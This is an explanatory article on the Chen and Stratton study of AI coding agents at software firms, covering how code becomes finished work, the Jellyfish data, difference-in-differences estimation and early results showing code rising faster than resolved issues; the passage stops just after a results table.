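# The Harvard study of AI coding agents: more code, little more finished software

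## How code becomes finished software, and what the study asked

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, found that software firms write much more code after adopting AI coding agents, which carry out programming tasks largely on their own, but finish only somewhat more work. In the draft of 4 August 2026, lines of code rose by 30%, with no statistically significant rise in finished work. The revision of 14 November, with data to August 2026, gives larger increases for both, 44% in lines of code and 13.7% in finished work, though the second is of borderline statistical significance, according to the software writer Chris Woodruff in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

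Code goes through a fairly long process before it becomes finished software. Following a single feature through a firm helps show how the amount of code can grow so much faster than the amount of finished software.

### From request to finished feature

A hypothetical firm sells appointment software to dentists. The software emails reminders to patients, but several clinics would like text messages instead.

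A product manager at the firm opens an issue in Jira, Atlassian's program for tracking work. An issue is one piece of work, with a description, a person responsible and a status that ends in something like "done". This one might read "let each patient choose between email and text". If the firm has bigger plans for its reminders (translations, a second reminder on the day, a link for cancelling), the manager opens an issue for each part and groups them under an epic, which is a whole project or feature made of many issues. An epic often involves several teams, according to Atlassian's *Agile epics*, and almost always takes several sprints, the short fixed periods in which many software teams plan their work.

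An engineer picks up the issue and starts writing code on a branch, a separate copy of the firm's shared code where her changes can't break anything for anyone else. Every so often she makes a commit, a saved set of changes. The text-message feature might take five commits: a place in the database for the patient's choice, a settings page, the connection to a texting service, a test, and a correction to the test.

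When everything works on her own machine, she submits a pull request, a set of changes for review before they join the shared code. It is called a pull request because she is asking the keepers of the shared code to pull her changes in. Many firms do this on GitHub, a site for storing code and working on it together. A reviewer who opens the request sees a description, a discussion, the list of commits, and the results of automated tests, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*.

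The pull request then goes through code review, in which a colleague reads the changes, comments on particular lines and gives approval. The colleague might ask what happens if a patient chooses text messages but has never given a mobile number. The engineer hadn't thought of that, so she adds a sixth commit, and the colleague looks again and approves. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the main reason for review is to catch bugs and other problems before they reach the main branch, the version of the code that everyone shares. Review also takes time, some of it spent waiting, since the colleague has other work to do.

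After approval, someone merges the pull request, which adds the changes to the main branch. The firm then deploys the new code, putting it on the machines that real clinics use (engineers call these "production"). The manager can now mark the Jira issue as resolved, and can do the same for the epic once its other issues are done.

Chen and Stratton measure coding by lines of code added, commits and pull requests. They measure output by resolved issues and resolved epics, which together make up "finished work" in the figures above. (The 13.7% in the November version refers to issues.) They also measure the steps between coding and output, and found that review slowed down once firms had agents.

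### Assistants and agents

An AI coding assistant suggests code as the engineer types, or answers questions in a chat window, while the engineer does the work. The original GitHub Copilot was one such tool, and LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, describes it as autocomplete. At the dental-software firm, the engineer would type the name of a function that sends a text message, and the assistant would propose the next eight lines, which she could accept, change or ignore. She would still have to open the right files, run the tests and work out why one failed.

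With an AI coding agent, she can hand over the task itself. She gives the agent the text of the Jira issue, and it searches the firm's code, edits the files it needs, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison bases his definition on that loop, in which a language model writes code and tools then compile, run or test it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's agent Codex, contrasts agents with chatbots. A chatbot responds to each question or instruction, while an agent is given a job of many steps and can inspect files and run commands along the way. Anthropic's Claude Code is also an agent of this type.

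Cursor, a code editor with AI built into it, is harder to classify. In an earlier post for the analytics company Jellyfish, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton grouped Cursor with Copilot as an interactive tool and gave Codex and Devin as examples of agents. But Cursor and Copilot now have agent modes too, so a product's name no longer reliably shows how a firm uses it.

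An assistant speeds up work within the coding step. An agent can do everything from the open issue to the submitted pull request, and an engineer can run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. All of those agents' pull requests then go to somebody for review. Previously, one person had written and understood the code before a second person read it. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to look at it closely.

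### If one step speeds up, does the firm deliver more?

It depends on the other steps, and a little made-up arithmetic shows how much.

Suppose the text-message feature takes ten working days from open issue to deployment, and the engineer spends three of them writing code. She spends the other seven finding out what the clinics want, waiting for review, answering comments and waiting for the next deployment. A tool that doubles her coding speed saves a day and a half, so the feature is ready only 15% sooner.

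Suppose a team's engineers write ten pull requests a week and their colleagues can review ten. If agents raise the number written to thirteen but reviewers still get through ten, the team still ships ten a week, and three more join the review queue each week. After four weeks, twelve are waiting. Review has become a bottleneck, the step that limits the output of the whole process.

Suppose instead that the reviewers had some slack and could have handled twelve from the start. Then 30% more code yields 20% more finished work. Economists would call this a pass-through of two thirds, meaning that two thirds of the gain in code written shows up as a gain in finished work. The Chen and Stratton study tries to measure pass-through in real firms and to find out where the rest of the gain goes. It also asks whether firms end up employing fewer people.

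The same reasoning applies outside software. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute, points out that a company's slowest stage sets the pace for the rest, whatever the company makes. In a factory, that stage might be one machine. Chen and Stratton place their work in a line of economic research, going back to Michael Kremer in 1993, on production that needs several complementary tasks. In such production, doing more of one task is worth little unless the others keep up. AI fits the theory rather well, because it helps a great deal with some tasks and hardly at all with others.

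A coding gain can also be lost for reasons other than a bottleneck in review. Chen and Stratton suggest that the extra code may contain errors, or that the firm may never deploy it. Nicholas Arcolano, head of research at Jellyfish, has offered other possible explanations. The limit might lie before the coding starts, in gathering requirements and making design decisions. Engineers might spend the hours they save on more testing or on cleaning up old code, which is useful but doesn't show up as new features. Companies might be cautious and give the AI low-risk maintenance work. Or it might be too early to see an effect.

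These explanations would produce different patterns in the data, which is the best reason to follow the work step by step. If the firm were short of decisions about what to build, engineers would run out of issues to work on, and there would be no particular reason for pull requests to queue. If engineers were putting their spare hours into tests, the amount of code would rise, but reviewers wouldn't need to send more of it back. If review were the limit, pull requests should wait longer. For agents, Chen and Stratton found longer waits, along with more comments and more requests for revision. Review is therefore the most likely explanation, though the findings don't rule out the others, and several could be true at the same firm at once.

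### The authors and the versions of the paper

In their post for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton say they are doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard who research how AI affects the labour market. Chen's first degree was in mathematics and economics at MIT, and Stratton studied economics at the University of Sydney. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* is Chen's job market paper, the research a new economist submits when applying for academic posts.

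Chen and Stratton's data come from Jellyfish, which sells software that companies use to see what their engineering teams are doing. Jellyfish has a commercial interest in the subject, but under the research agreement it checked the manuscript only for proprietary information and did not review the science. The researchers list their funders as the Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship, Schmidt Sciences and a Harvard programme on inequality.

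The project began with assistants. An earlier post covered only these interactive tools, and in it Chen and Stratton warned that agents "may have vastly different impacts". The first version of the paper is dated 7 January 2026. In March, Jellyfish (2026) announced the joint research with Harvard in a press release.

Arcolano's undated post for Jellyfish describes a preliminary version of the study that covered 500 companies. That version had already found faster coding but no significant increase in what the firms delivered. Arcolano also wrote that pull requests were "moving through pipelines faster", and said that this matched Jellyfish's own data and its conversations with customers. In the August and November drafts, however, reviews get slower after firms adopt agents. The difference may be due to the tools, since an assistant helps an engineer finish a pull request sooner and adds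 only a few extra pull requests, whereas agents add many. This is a guess, because the post doesn't separate the two kinds of tool.

The August version, which covers 718 firms with data to March 2026, was current when the press reported on the study. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, covered the subject for the technology site TechRadar on 12 October, under a headline about a human bottleneck. WinFuture's German report, *Programmier-KI produziert zwar mehr Code, aber nicht mehr Software* (2026), followed the next day. A month later Chen and Stratton replaced the draft with the November version, which covers fewer firms (655) but, as Woodruff notes, runs to August 2026, giving firms five more months to get used to working with agents. The October news therefore reported the older result, in which the rise in finished work was too small to distinguish from zero.

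### Finished work and released software

Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues and epics in Jira, not programs or new versions released to the public. WinFuture's headline, which translates as "Programming AI does produce more code, but not more software", and Jellyfish's phrase "features shipped" both suggest a count of public releases.

Resolved issues and releases are related, but the number of issues per release varies. Chen and Stratton treat the resolution of an issue as the point when a body of coding work goes into production, so a resolved issue is much closer to a shipped feature than a commit is. A release is a version of a program published to users, such as an update in an app store, and one release may include forty resolved issues. A firm whose program runs on the web may deploy new code several times a day and never publish a numbered version. It can also deploy a feature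 and leave it switched off for months.

Some issues concern work that a customer wouldn't notice. For their earlier post, Chen and Stratton sorted millions of Jira issues into twelve categories, which included documentation, project management and administrative tasks as well as feature development and user interfaces. An engineer can resolve an issue by tidying up ten-year-old code or by adding text-message reminders.

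Each team decides how much work goes into one issue. If agents led engineers to take on bigger issues, a firm could produce considerably more software without resolving more issues, and the gain would not show up in the study's results. Chen and Stratton checked for this in the August version by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change after firms adopted AI. This is decent evidence that issues did not get bigger, although it depends on how well the predictions capture the real size of a task.

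The October headlines also went too far in ruling out any increase with the phrase "Not more software." The August estimates for finished work were small but positive, and a finding of "no statistically significant increase" leaves open the possibility of a modest real one.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) did count actual releases, following developers' work through to what they published. It then checked four large app marketplaces to see whether new apps were appearing and whether people were using them.

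## What the Jellyfish data record

Chen and Stratton could track work at hundreds of firms because Jellyfish had already gathered the records for its customers. Jellyfish says these customers include the betting company DraftKings, the estate agency Keller Williams and Blue Yonder, which makes supply-chain software. The "software firms" in the study are therefore probably better described as firms that employ software engineers, since some may earn their money from something other than software.

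A new customer connects its existing accounts to Jellyfish's platform. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, says that Jellyfish can connect to dozens of services, including GitHub, the similar sites GitLab and Bitbucket, and Jira, and that engineers don't have to change how they work. For a researcher, data from these services has a big advantage over a survey, because nobody has to remember how long a review took months earlier. But engineers create these records to run projects, and the records leave out much that a researcher would like to know.

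### The five kinds of record

The study combines staff information with data from code systems such as GitHub, issue trackers such as Jira, calendars, and usage of three AI tools (GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). Work on the dental-software firm's text-message feature could appear in all five sources.

GitHub would record the engineer's commits, the number of lines she added, when she submitted her pull request, and when her colleague commented on and approved it. Researchers can use these records to measure how much code a firm writes and how long its pull requests wait, but the records are much less useful for judging quality. Six hundred lines might be a well-built feature or a clumsy version of something that needed eighty. It is also hard to tell how carefully the colleague read the change, because if he or she studies it for an hour and then types "looks good", GitHub records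 only the comment and when it was posted.

Jira would show the issue, who was working on it and the date somebody marked it as resolved. That date is accurate only if people keep Jira up to date. An engineer might finish on Tuesday and forget to change the status until Friday, or a manager might close forty abandoned issues in one afternoon.

Even with tidy records, issue data are hard to interpret. In *No Silver Bullets*, Flournoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied cycle time, the time from a ticket's creation to its completion, using more than 55,000 observations from 216 organisations. Their statistical model separates differences between individuals from differences between organisations, and they warn of pitfalls in judging software work by its speed. Chen and Stratton mainly count issues resolved, which avoids some of the problems with timing but still depends on the same status changes.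 Comparing each firm with its own past helps, because a habit of closing issues slowly affects the figures both before and after the firm adopts AI, and so mostly cancels out. But if a firm changes its habits when it adopts AI, that change could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Jira issues also contain text, which the researchers can use to see what kind of work an issue involves. For their earlier post, Chen and Stratton had descriptions of about 17 million issues, too many to read. They had a language model, GPT-4o mini, label 1% of them, spread across the companies, and then trained a smaller neural network to apply the same labels to the rest. This method can distinguish a bug from a new feature reasonably well if the engineer wrote a decent description, but an issue that just reads "fix reminders" gives the model very little information.

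Bugs appear in the data when someone opens an issue about them. Woodruff notes that the study has no data on incidents such as outages. If a bad update stopped every clinic from opening its calendar for an hour, the firm might log one bug report, just as it would for a misspelt button. A steady number of bug reports is therefore fairly weak evidence that the software is as reliable as before.

Calendars show how much time people spend in meetings, but not whether an engineer is writing code, reading a colleague's pull request or taking a break between them. They also miss informal conversations that settle a question before anyone schedules a call. Staff information helps match all this activity to a firm's employees, though a job title is only a rough guide to what someone does.

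The AI usage records matter most for the study's design because the researchers use them to date each firm's adoption. In the earlier post, which covered only assistants, Chen and Stratton dated adoption to the day a firm began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. They got those dates through Jellyfish's connections to the two tools rather than from managers' memories or press releases. But a licence doesn't mean that everyone uses the tool. A firm with 500 engineers might have 40 who use it every day and a few hundred who tried it once.

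The records also miss some AI use. According to Sacra's *Jellyfish's Telemetry Blind Spots*, the platform doesn't track ChatGPT. Sacra also lists Cursor and Claude Code as gaps, but Chen and Stratton have usage data for both. Engineers who paste code into a chat window or pay for their own subscriptions still go unrecorded. The August version's list of three tools also leaves out Codex, so a firm that had given Codex to all its engineers might be recorded as having no agents. Its code output would rise along with that of the recorded adopters, which would shrink the difference between them and the recorded non-adopters. Such gaps would make the measured effects of AI too small.

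### How many firms, people and events

The first figures below come from the August draft. Woodruff reports the November figures, and *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of the German software architecture programme Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same numbers of firms and people.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| People | about 700,000 | 720,542 |
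| Work events | about 300 million | 445 million |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |

An event is a single recorded piece of activity, such as a commit, a Jira issue or a calendar entry.

The November version has 63 fewer firms, and Woodruff doesn't give a reason. Some customers may have left Jellyfish or withdrawn from the research, or Chen and Stratton may have become stricter about how complete a firm's records had to be. Stricter standards would be a fairly harmless improvement, but departures could matter if the firms that left were the ones where AI had disappointed. Because the two versions differ in their firms as well as their end dates, five more months of practice with agents may not explain all of the change in results between August and November.

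It's also a little odd that the number of events rose by nearly half when the period grew only from 63 months to 68. If the new months accounted for the whole increase, they would average about 29 million events each, compared with just under 5 million a month before. Agents produce more commits, but it's hard to believe they produce that many more. The researchers probably counted some new kinds of event, or obtained fuller records for firms already in the data.

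Woodruff calls the 720,542 people engineers, and the German programme calls them developers. In the August draft, Chen and Stratton use the broader word "workers" for a similar total, which seems safer. The November figure averages about 1,100 people per firm. Jellyfish says the preliminary version of the study covered 100,000 software engineers at 500 companies, or 200 per company, and Jellyfish's own benchmark has fewer than 300 per company. The larger total probably includes people who have left since 2021, and product managers and others who use Jira or a calendar but never write code.

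For measuring the effect of AI, the number of firms matters more than the number of people. Suppose a firm gives all its engineers Claude Code in the same month that it reorganises its teams. With records for 1,100 people, a researcher can see precisely how the firm's output changed, but can't tell which of the two events changed it. To separate them, the researcher needs data from other firms that adopted the tool at other times and didn't reorganise. With 655 firms, the study is still large by this standard.

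### Employment records and interviews

To see whether firms employed fewer people after adopting AI, Chen and Stratton needed a count of everyone at the firm, including the sales staff and lawyers who don't use Jira. They counted the people who list the firm as their employer on LinkedIn. But people maintain their own profiles, and someone who loses a job in March may not update hers until she finds another in September, so layoffs could take months to show up in full.

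For engineers only, the researchers also counted who was active on Jellyfish. This measure responds faster, but a change in activity can look like a change in employment. An engineer who becomes a full-time manager might drop out of the count while still employed at the firm. If a firm connected an existing team of twenty to the platform, it might appear to have hired twenty people. The two measures are prone to different errors, so a large change in both would be more convincing than a change in one.

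The researchers also interviewed 21 people, according to Woodruff. Interviews can reveal things the platform doesn't record. For example, one engineer said AI-generated commits had caused outages at their company, which then required senior approval for such code. With 21 interviews, researchers can learn that this happens and roughly how, but not how often.

For the earlier post, Chen and Stratton used conversations with engineers and managers to decide which types of work AI coding tools could affect most. They chose work that relies on coding and needs little knowledge of the particular company, such as a change to a user interface. They put security work in the other group because it requires more of that knowledge. The division is sensible, but it reflects what people thought assistants could do. An agent that can search a firm's entire code might well change which work belongs in each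 group.

### Which firms are in the sample

Jellyfish's customers chose to pay for a detailed picture of their engineering work, so they are not a random sample of firms with engineers. Woodruff presumes that they are therefore more disciplined than the average firm. The earlier post narrowed the sample further by using data only from client firms that had "opted into research". A firm that knew its engineering was chaotic might have been less willing to sign up.

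The sample probably leans towards larger firms as well, because a start-up with three engineers has little need for software that tracks their work. Such a firm may have no formal review, in which case agents can't create a review queue. People who write software alone or volunteer on open-source projects are also unlikely to be Jellyfish customers.

It isn't obvious which way this skews the results. A well-run firm should notice when pull requests pile up and can move people to review them, while a badly run firm might let the queue grow and turn even less of its extra code into finished work. If so, the results for Jellyfish's customers are too optimistic for other firms.

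But a disciplined firm is also more likely to insist on proper review. At a firm where colleagues approve everything after a quick glance, more code could go straight into production and cause bugs and outages later. Finished work, as measured by resolved issues, might then rise more than it did in the study. Of the findings, slower review probably depends most on the type of firm, since it requires a review process that people take seriously. The increase in code seems more likely to hold elsewhere.

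Engineers at these firms may also know that managers are watching the numbers. Jellyfish sells dashboards that relate a team's use of AI to its productivity. If a manager hopes to see more pull requests after an expensive purchase, an engineer can split one into three without much difficulty. Chen and Stratton use several measures, which gives some protection against this, because splitting a pull request doesn't add lines of code or resolve more issues.

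These problems cast more doubt on whether the results apply to other firms than on the results themselves. The researchers compare Jellyfish customers with one another, so they aren't comparing early adopters of agents with badly organised firms that have never measured their work.

### Jellyfish's interest in the result

Jellyfish sells tools for measuring the effects of AI, and some of its publicity reports larger gains than the study does. In its press release, Jellyfish quotes an engineering manager at TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, who says the number of epics the firm resolved per month doubled after it added tools from Augment Code, an AI coding company. This is one customer's before-and-after comparison, published to attract more customers. Across all the firms in the August version of the study, Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant rise in resolved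 epics.

Jellyfish could have used either result to sell its product, which makes it less likely that commercial interest pushed the findings in one particular direction. Large gains would have been good for the company, but so is a finding that the gains disappear somewhere between the code and the customer, because Jellyfish offers to find out where. In his post about the preliminary version, Arcolano advised engineering leaders to map their delivery pipelines and look for the places where work gets stuck, which Jellyfish's customers can do with its product.

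The formal arrangements are also reassuring. Jellyfish checked the manuscript only for proprietary information, and Chen and Stratton don't list the company among their funders. But they thank several Jellyfish employees, including Arcolano, for their expertise on AI and software engineering, so the company contributed advice as well as data. Chen and Stratton say the conclusions are their own.

The data belong to a private company and contain its customers' records. Chen and Stratton based their results on aggregated and anonymised data, which protects the firms but makes it hard for an outsider to check a strange figure against what was happening at a particular firm. Another economist would need access to the same proprietary data to rerun the analysis.

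## How the effect of adopting AI was estimated

Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes at a firm. This method compares the change at firms that adopt a tool with the change over the same months at firms that don't have it.

Suppose a firm writes 100 units of code a month, adopts an agent, and then writes 140 a month. A similar firm that does not adopt one goes from 100 to 110 over the same period. The second firm's increase of 10 is an estimate of how much the first firm's output would have grown without the agent, so the estimated effect of the agent is 40 minus 10, or 30 units a month.

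The two firms don't need to start at the same level. A bigger comparison firm that went from 500 to 510 would also give an effect of 30 units. But its code grew by only 2%, so a researcher working in percentages would expect the adopting firm to reach 102 without the agent, and would estimate the effect at 38 units. The method therefore works best when the firms are reasonably alike.

The method assumes that, without the agent, the adopting firm would have changed by as much as the comparison firm. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check it directly, because nobody can see what the adopting firm would have done without the agent.

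### Firms that adopt at different times

The firms Chen and Stratton studied adopted AI tools on many different dates, which is called staggered adoption. Lundberg and Xu (2026), in *Causal inference in staggered adoption panels*, give the example of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme. States adopted it in different years between 1966 and 1970, so researchers could compare states that had it with states that didn't yet.

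Firms adopted agents at different times, which helps in estimating the effect. If they had all adopted in the same month, there would be no firms left to compare them with, and anything else that happened that month would look like an effect of agents. But staggered adoption can also make comparisons misleading, because some firms have already adopted agents when others are just starting.

Three imaginary firms would each write 100 units of code a month without agents. An agent adds 10 units in its first month, 20 in its second and 30 in its third, because the engineers get better at using it.

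| | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, adopts in March | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Firm B, adopts in May | 100 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Firm C, never adopts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Firm B writes 10 more units in May than in April. Firm C's output doesn't change, so comparing B with C gives the correct effect of 10. But Firm A's output also rises by 10, because its engineers are still improving. Comparing B with A gives an effect of zero, even though the agent is raising output at both firms.

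The error arises because the effect grows over time. If the agent had added a constant 10 units from the first month, Firm A's output would have been steady by May, and A would have been a good comparison. Effects that fade cause the opposite error. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor and found a burst of extra code in the first month that had disappeared after two months. Using a project whose output was falling after such a burst as the comparison would make the effect on the next adopter look larger than it was.

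For years, the usual way to analyse this kind of data was two-way fixed effects, a regression with a control for each firm (or worker) and each month. It pools all comparisons, including bad ones like B with A. If the benefits of a tool grow with practice, as seems likely for agents, the regression tends to underestimate the tool's effect. Chen and Stratton used this method in their earlier post on assistants, with controls for worker and month.

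Newer estimators avoid the problem by comparing adopters only with firms that have not adopted yet. He and colleagues used one that the economist Kirill Borusyak and co-authors developed. The researcher uses only the months in which firms had no tool to estimate each firm's normal output and the month-to-month changes shared across firms. The researcher then predicts what an adopter would have produced without the tool and subtracts that from what it actually produced. For Firm B in May, the prediction is 100 and the actual figure is 110, which gives the correct effect of 10.

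Even firms that haven't adopted yet are an imperfect comparison, because many of them soon will. Lundberg and Xu point out that the question "what if this firm had not adopted?" can mean two things. Suppose a firm adopts agents in March and a researcher measures its output in December. If the legal department had blocked the purchase only in March, the firm would probably have bought agents by June and had them for most of the year anyway. If the legal department had banned agents until December, the firm would have had none.

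Most people who ask what agents do for a firm probably want to compare using them with a full ban. Lundberg and Xu show that common methods can't answer that question, because the comparison group and the weights on its members have to change over time. By December, the firms that still have no agents may be unusual, with a larger share of banks and defence contractors than in March. This matters more when agents spread faster.

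### When a firm counts as an adopter

Chen and Stratton treat each firm as adopting AI all at once, on a single date. In their earlier post, they dated the adoption of assistants from the start of a firm's business licence. The adoption of agents is harder to date because a firm can get one through a software update. According to He and colleagues, Cursor released its agent features in November 2024 and made them the default in February 2025. A firm that had been paying for Cursor since spring 2024 would have acquired an agent without signing a new contract.

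He and colleagues had no licence records for the open-source projects they studied, so they looked for a file of project-specific instructions for Cursor and dated adoption to the first commit that added or changed it. Such a file is better evidence of use than a licence, because it shows that somebody set the tool up. But this method misses projects whose developers used Cursor without writing one.

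Mistakes in the adoption date usually make the measured effect smaller. Chen and Stratton say that firms often run a small pilot before they buy. If twenty engineers spend three months trying out an agent, their extra code counts toward the "before" period and raises the baseline. If a firm buys licences in January but nobody logs in until April, the "after" period begins with three months in which the agent could not have had any effect.

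### Would the firms have followed the same path?

Chen and Stratton assume that without AI, early adopters would have followed similar paths to late adopters and firms that never adopted. They defend this assumption by pointing to how firms buy software. A firm has to gather information, get approval from its security and legal teams, and often run a pilot. How long this takes varies a lot between firms, and they argue that the variation is plausibly unrelated to how fast a firm is growing.

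Comparing firms that adopt earlier with firms that adopt later is convincing for some pairs of firms. For example, two companies might decide to buy Claude Code in the same week, but one has a lawyer who approves the contract in two weeks, while the other has a security committee that meets once a quarter. For the next few months, the slower company is a very good comparison for the faster one. If all adoption dates were set this way, they would be almost random. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) analyses staggered designs by treating the adoption date as random.

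But procurement explains only how long a firm takes once it has decided to buy, not why one firm started looking a year before another or why some never looked. A slow security committee may also be a sign of an older, more cautious company whose output would have grown slowly anyway.

Surveys of firms in general suggest that adopters differ from other firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that younger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler found in *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (2026) that adopters in Denmark were larger than non-adopters. Size alone isn't a serious problem, because difference-in-differences compares changes rather than levels. Age is more worrying, because young firms often grow quickly whether or not they use AI.

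Suppose the firm that went from 100 to 140 had just raised money and was about to hire, and that its new engineers would have taken it to 125 even without the agent, rather than the 110 inferred from the comparison firm. The agent's true effect would then be 15 units, half the estimate of 30. If a firm instead bought agents because it was in trouble and hoped to cut costs, the estimate would be too low.

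This kind of error would inflate the results for both code and finished work, because a growing firm writes more code and resolves more issues. So expected growth is not a good explanation for the gap between the two. For example, if growth added 10 percentage points to both results, and the measured rises were 30% in code and 10% in finished work, then adopting AI would have raised code by 20% and left finished work unchanged.

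Researchers usually test the assumption by checking whether future adopters were already pulling away from the other firms in the months before adoption. If they were, they would probably have kept doing so without AI. The Jellyfish records allow this test because they start in January 2021, several years before firms could buy coding agents. But similar paths before adoption don't prove that the paths would have stayed similar without AI. A firm that won a huge contract in May, then hired people and bought agents in June, would have looked normal until May.

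Other researchers have done more to separate the effect of adoption from growth that was already under way. Projects adopting Cursor might already have been growing faster than others, so a study by He and colleagues matched 806 of them with 1,380 projects that never adopted it but had behaved similarly over the previous six months. Bonin and colleagues compared how far employment at adopting and non-adopting firms had moved from each firm's existing trend. This accounts for steady differences in growth, but not for a sudden change like the May contract.

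In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) matched small firms on a Chinese e-commerce platform and checked the results with instrumental variables, a technique that requires a factor that affects the outcome only through whether a firm adopts AI. Both methods gave similar results, which is good evidence that the firms' own growth plans don't explain the effect. For software firms, a suitable factor might be how long a firm's legal department usually spends on any software contract, if someone could collect that data.

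Some firms change their code review rules when they adopt agents. Woodruff reports that one company introduced a senior-approval rule in response to outages from AI-generated commits. The extra waiting is a consequence of adopting AI, so it belongs in the estimate.

The estimate would be wrong if a new head of engineering bought agents because she liked them and separately decided that every pull request needed two approvals. Reviews would get slower from the month of adoption, and the method would wrongly attribute the delay to the agents. One such firm among hundreds makes little difference. But if new managers often do both, adding more firms to the data won't remove the error, and it would affect the results for review times more than the results for code.

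Many firms had Copilot or a similar tool before they adopted agents. At these firms, the effect of agents is what they add to the AI help a team already has, rather than the difference between agents and no AI. He and colleagues make the same point about their own results, since the projects they studied probably contained some AI-generated code before Cursor arrived. Adding the effect of assistants to the effect of agents wouldn't reliably give their combined effect, because an engineer who hands a whole task to an agent no longer needs the assistant's suggestions for it.

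Gains from assistants could also be mistaken for gains from agents. If a firm bought Copilot in January and its engineers were still getting better at it when the firm adopted agents in June, some of the improvement after June would have happened anyway. Comparing the firm with others that started using assistants at about the same time, rather than with firms that had never used them, would account for this.

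### When only some engineers use the tool

A firm can adopt a tool that most of its engineers don't use. If 40% of the staff use an agent that raises their output by 50%, and everyone else's output stays the same, average output at the firm rises by 20% (0.4 × 50%). Chen and Stratton suggest this is why their estimates for code are at the lower end of recent research, some of which measures the effect on the individuals who use the tools. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for MIT's business school, Eastwood reports that Demirer and colleagues found gains of 40% to 180% among developers using AI.

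It is normal for only some workers to use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed American workers and found that in most occupations fewer than half used generative AI for their jobs. The share is probably higher among software engineers, but use varies even among companies keen to adopt AI. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) studied large firms that had volunteered to try Microsoft's Copilot for office work early, and found that the best predictor of whether someone used it was which firm they worked for, ahead of their industry or role.

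So the firm-level estimate is better for predicting what happens when a firm buys the tool than what happens when an engineer uses it. Dividing the estimate by the share of engineers who use the tool, which would turn 20% back into 50%, gives the effect on users only if the tool doesn't affect anyone else. But an engineer who never uses an agent may get less of her own work done because she has to review what her colleagues' agents wrote.

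When code and finished work are both measured across the whole firm, partial use of agents doesn't explain why finished work rises less. Suppose the 40% who use agents write 50% more code and finish 25% more work. The firm then writes 20% more code and finishes 10% more work. Pass-through, the percentage rise in finished work divided by the percentage rise in code, is one half both among the users and across the firm.

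In the August version, Chen and Stratton describe the gain in code as individual and the change in finished work as firm-wide, which slightly complicates comparing the two. If a firm had 10% fewer engineers and each wrote 30% more code, its total code would rise by only 17%. They found no significant change in employment, which makes this less of a concern, but how much less depends on how precise that estimate is.

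### What a statistically insignificant result can rule out

An estimate from a few hundred firms is never exact, because a different few hundred would have given a somewhat different number. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, usually a 95% interval, which is a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If they repeated a study many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect, provided the method's assumptions held.

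A result is statistically insignificant when its confidence interval includes zero. For example, suppose a study estimates that agents raise finished work by 4%, with an interval from a fall of 4% to a rise of 12%. The researchers can't conclude that finished work rose, because the interval includes zero. But they also can't rule out a rise of 10%, which would be valuable to a firm. The study does give good evidence against a rise of 25%, which is far outside the interval.

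For agents, the August data ruled out a rise in finished work of more than 12%. This supports Chen and Stratton's claim that finished work did not keep up with code, which rose by 30%. But the 30% estimate has its own confidence interval, so comparing it with the 12% upper limit is not a proper test of the difference. If the interval for code had extended down to 10%, the two results could have been compatible with the same true effect.

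In the August results for assistants, lines of code rose by 12% and commits by 9%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. The estimate for lines is less certain, probably because line counts vary more from month to month. A single commit can add thousands of lines if it includes a file that a program generated.

An estimate near zero is good evidence of no effect only if its confidence interval is narrow. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied AI chatbots and the Danish labour market, and ruled out effects on earnings and working hours larger than 2%. Chen and Stratton's August result for total employment after firms adopted agents is nearly as precise, ruling out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their result for engineers alone rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so it is consistent with a firm of 100 engineers losing ten of them.

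The 13.7% rise in resolved issues in the November version is above the upper end of the August version's interval. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because an interval describes the average effect at the firms and in the months studied, and both the firms and the months changed between versions.

The estimated 13.7% increase in finished work is only borderline significant, so its confidence interval must start close to zero. If the interval is roughly symmetrical, it ends near 27%. The November data would then be consistent with anything from almost no increase to about twice that estimate, which is still less than the 44% rise in lines of code.

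## More code, and how much more finished work

With agents, code rose faster than finished work, whether code is measured in lines, commits or pull requests. The August figures below come from Chen and Stratton's draft. The November figures come from Woodruff's summary, which leaves out commits and epics.

| | Assistants, August version | Agents, August version | Agents, November version |
|---|---|---|---|
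| Lines of code | 12% (not significant) | 30% | 44% |
| Commits | 9% | 20% | – |
| Pull requests | 5% (not significant) | 23% | 35.7% |
| Resolved issues | small rise (not significant) | small rise (not significant) | 13.7% (borderline) |
| Resolved epics | small rise (not significant) | small rise (not significant) | – |

### How much more code

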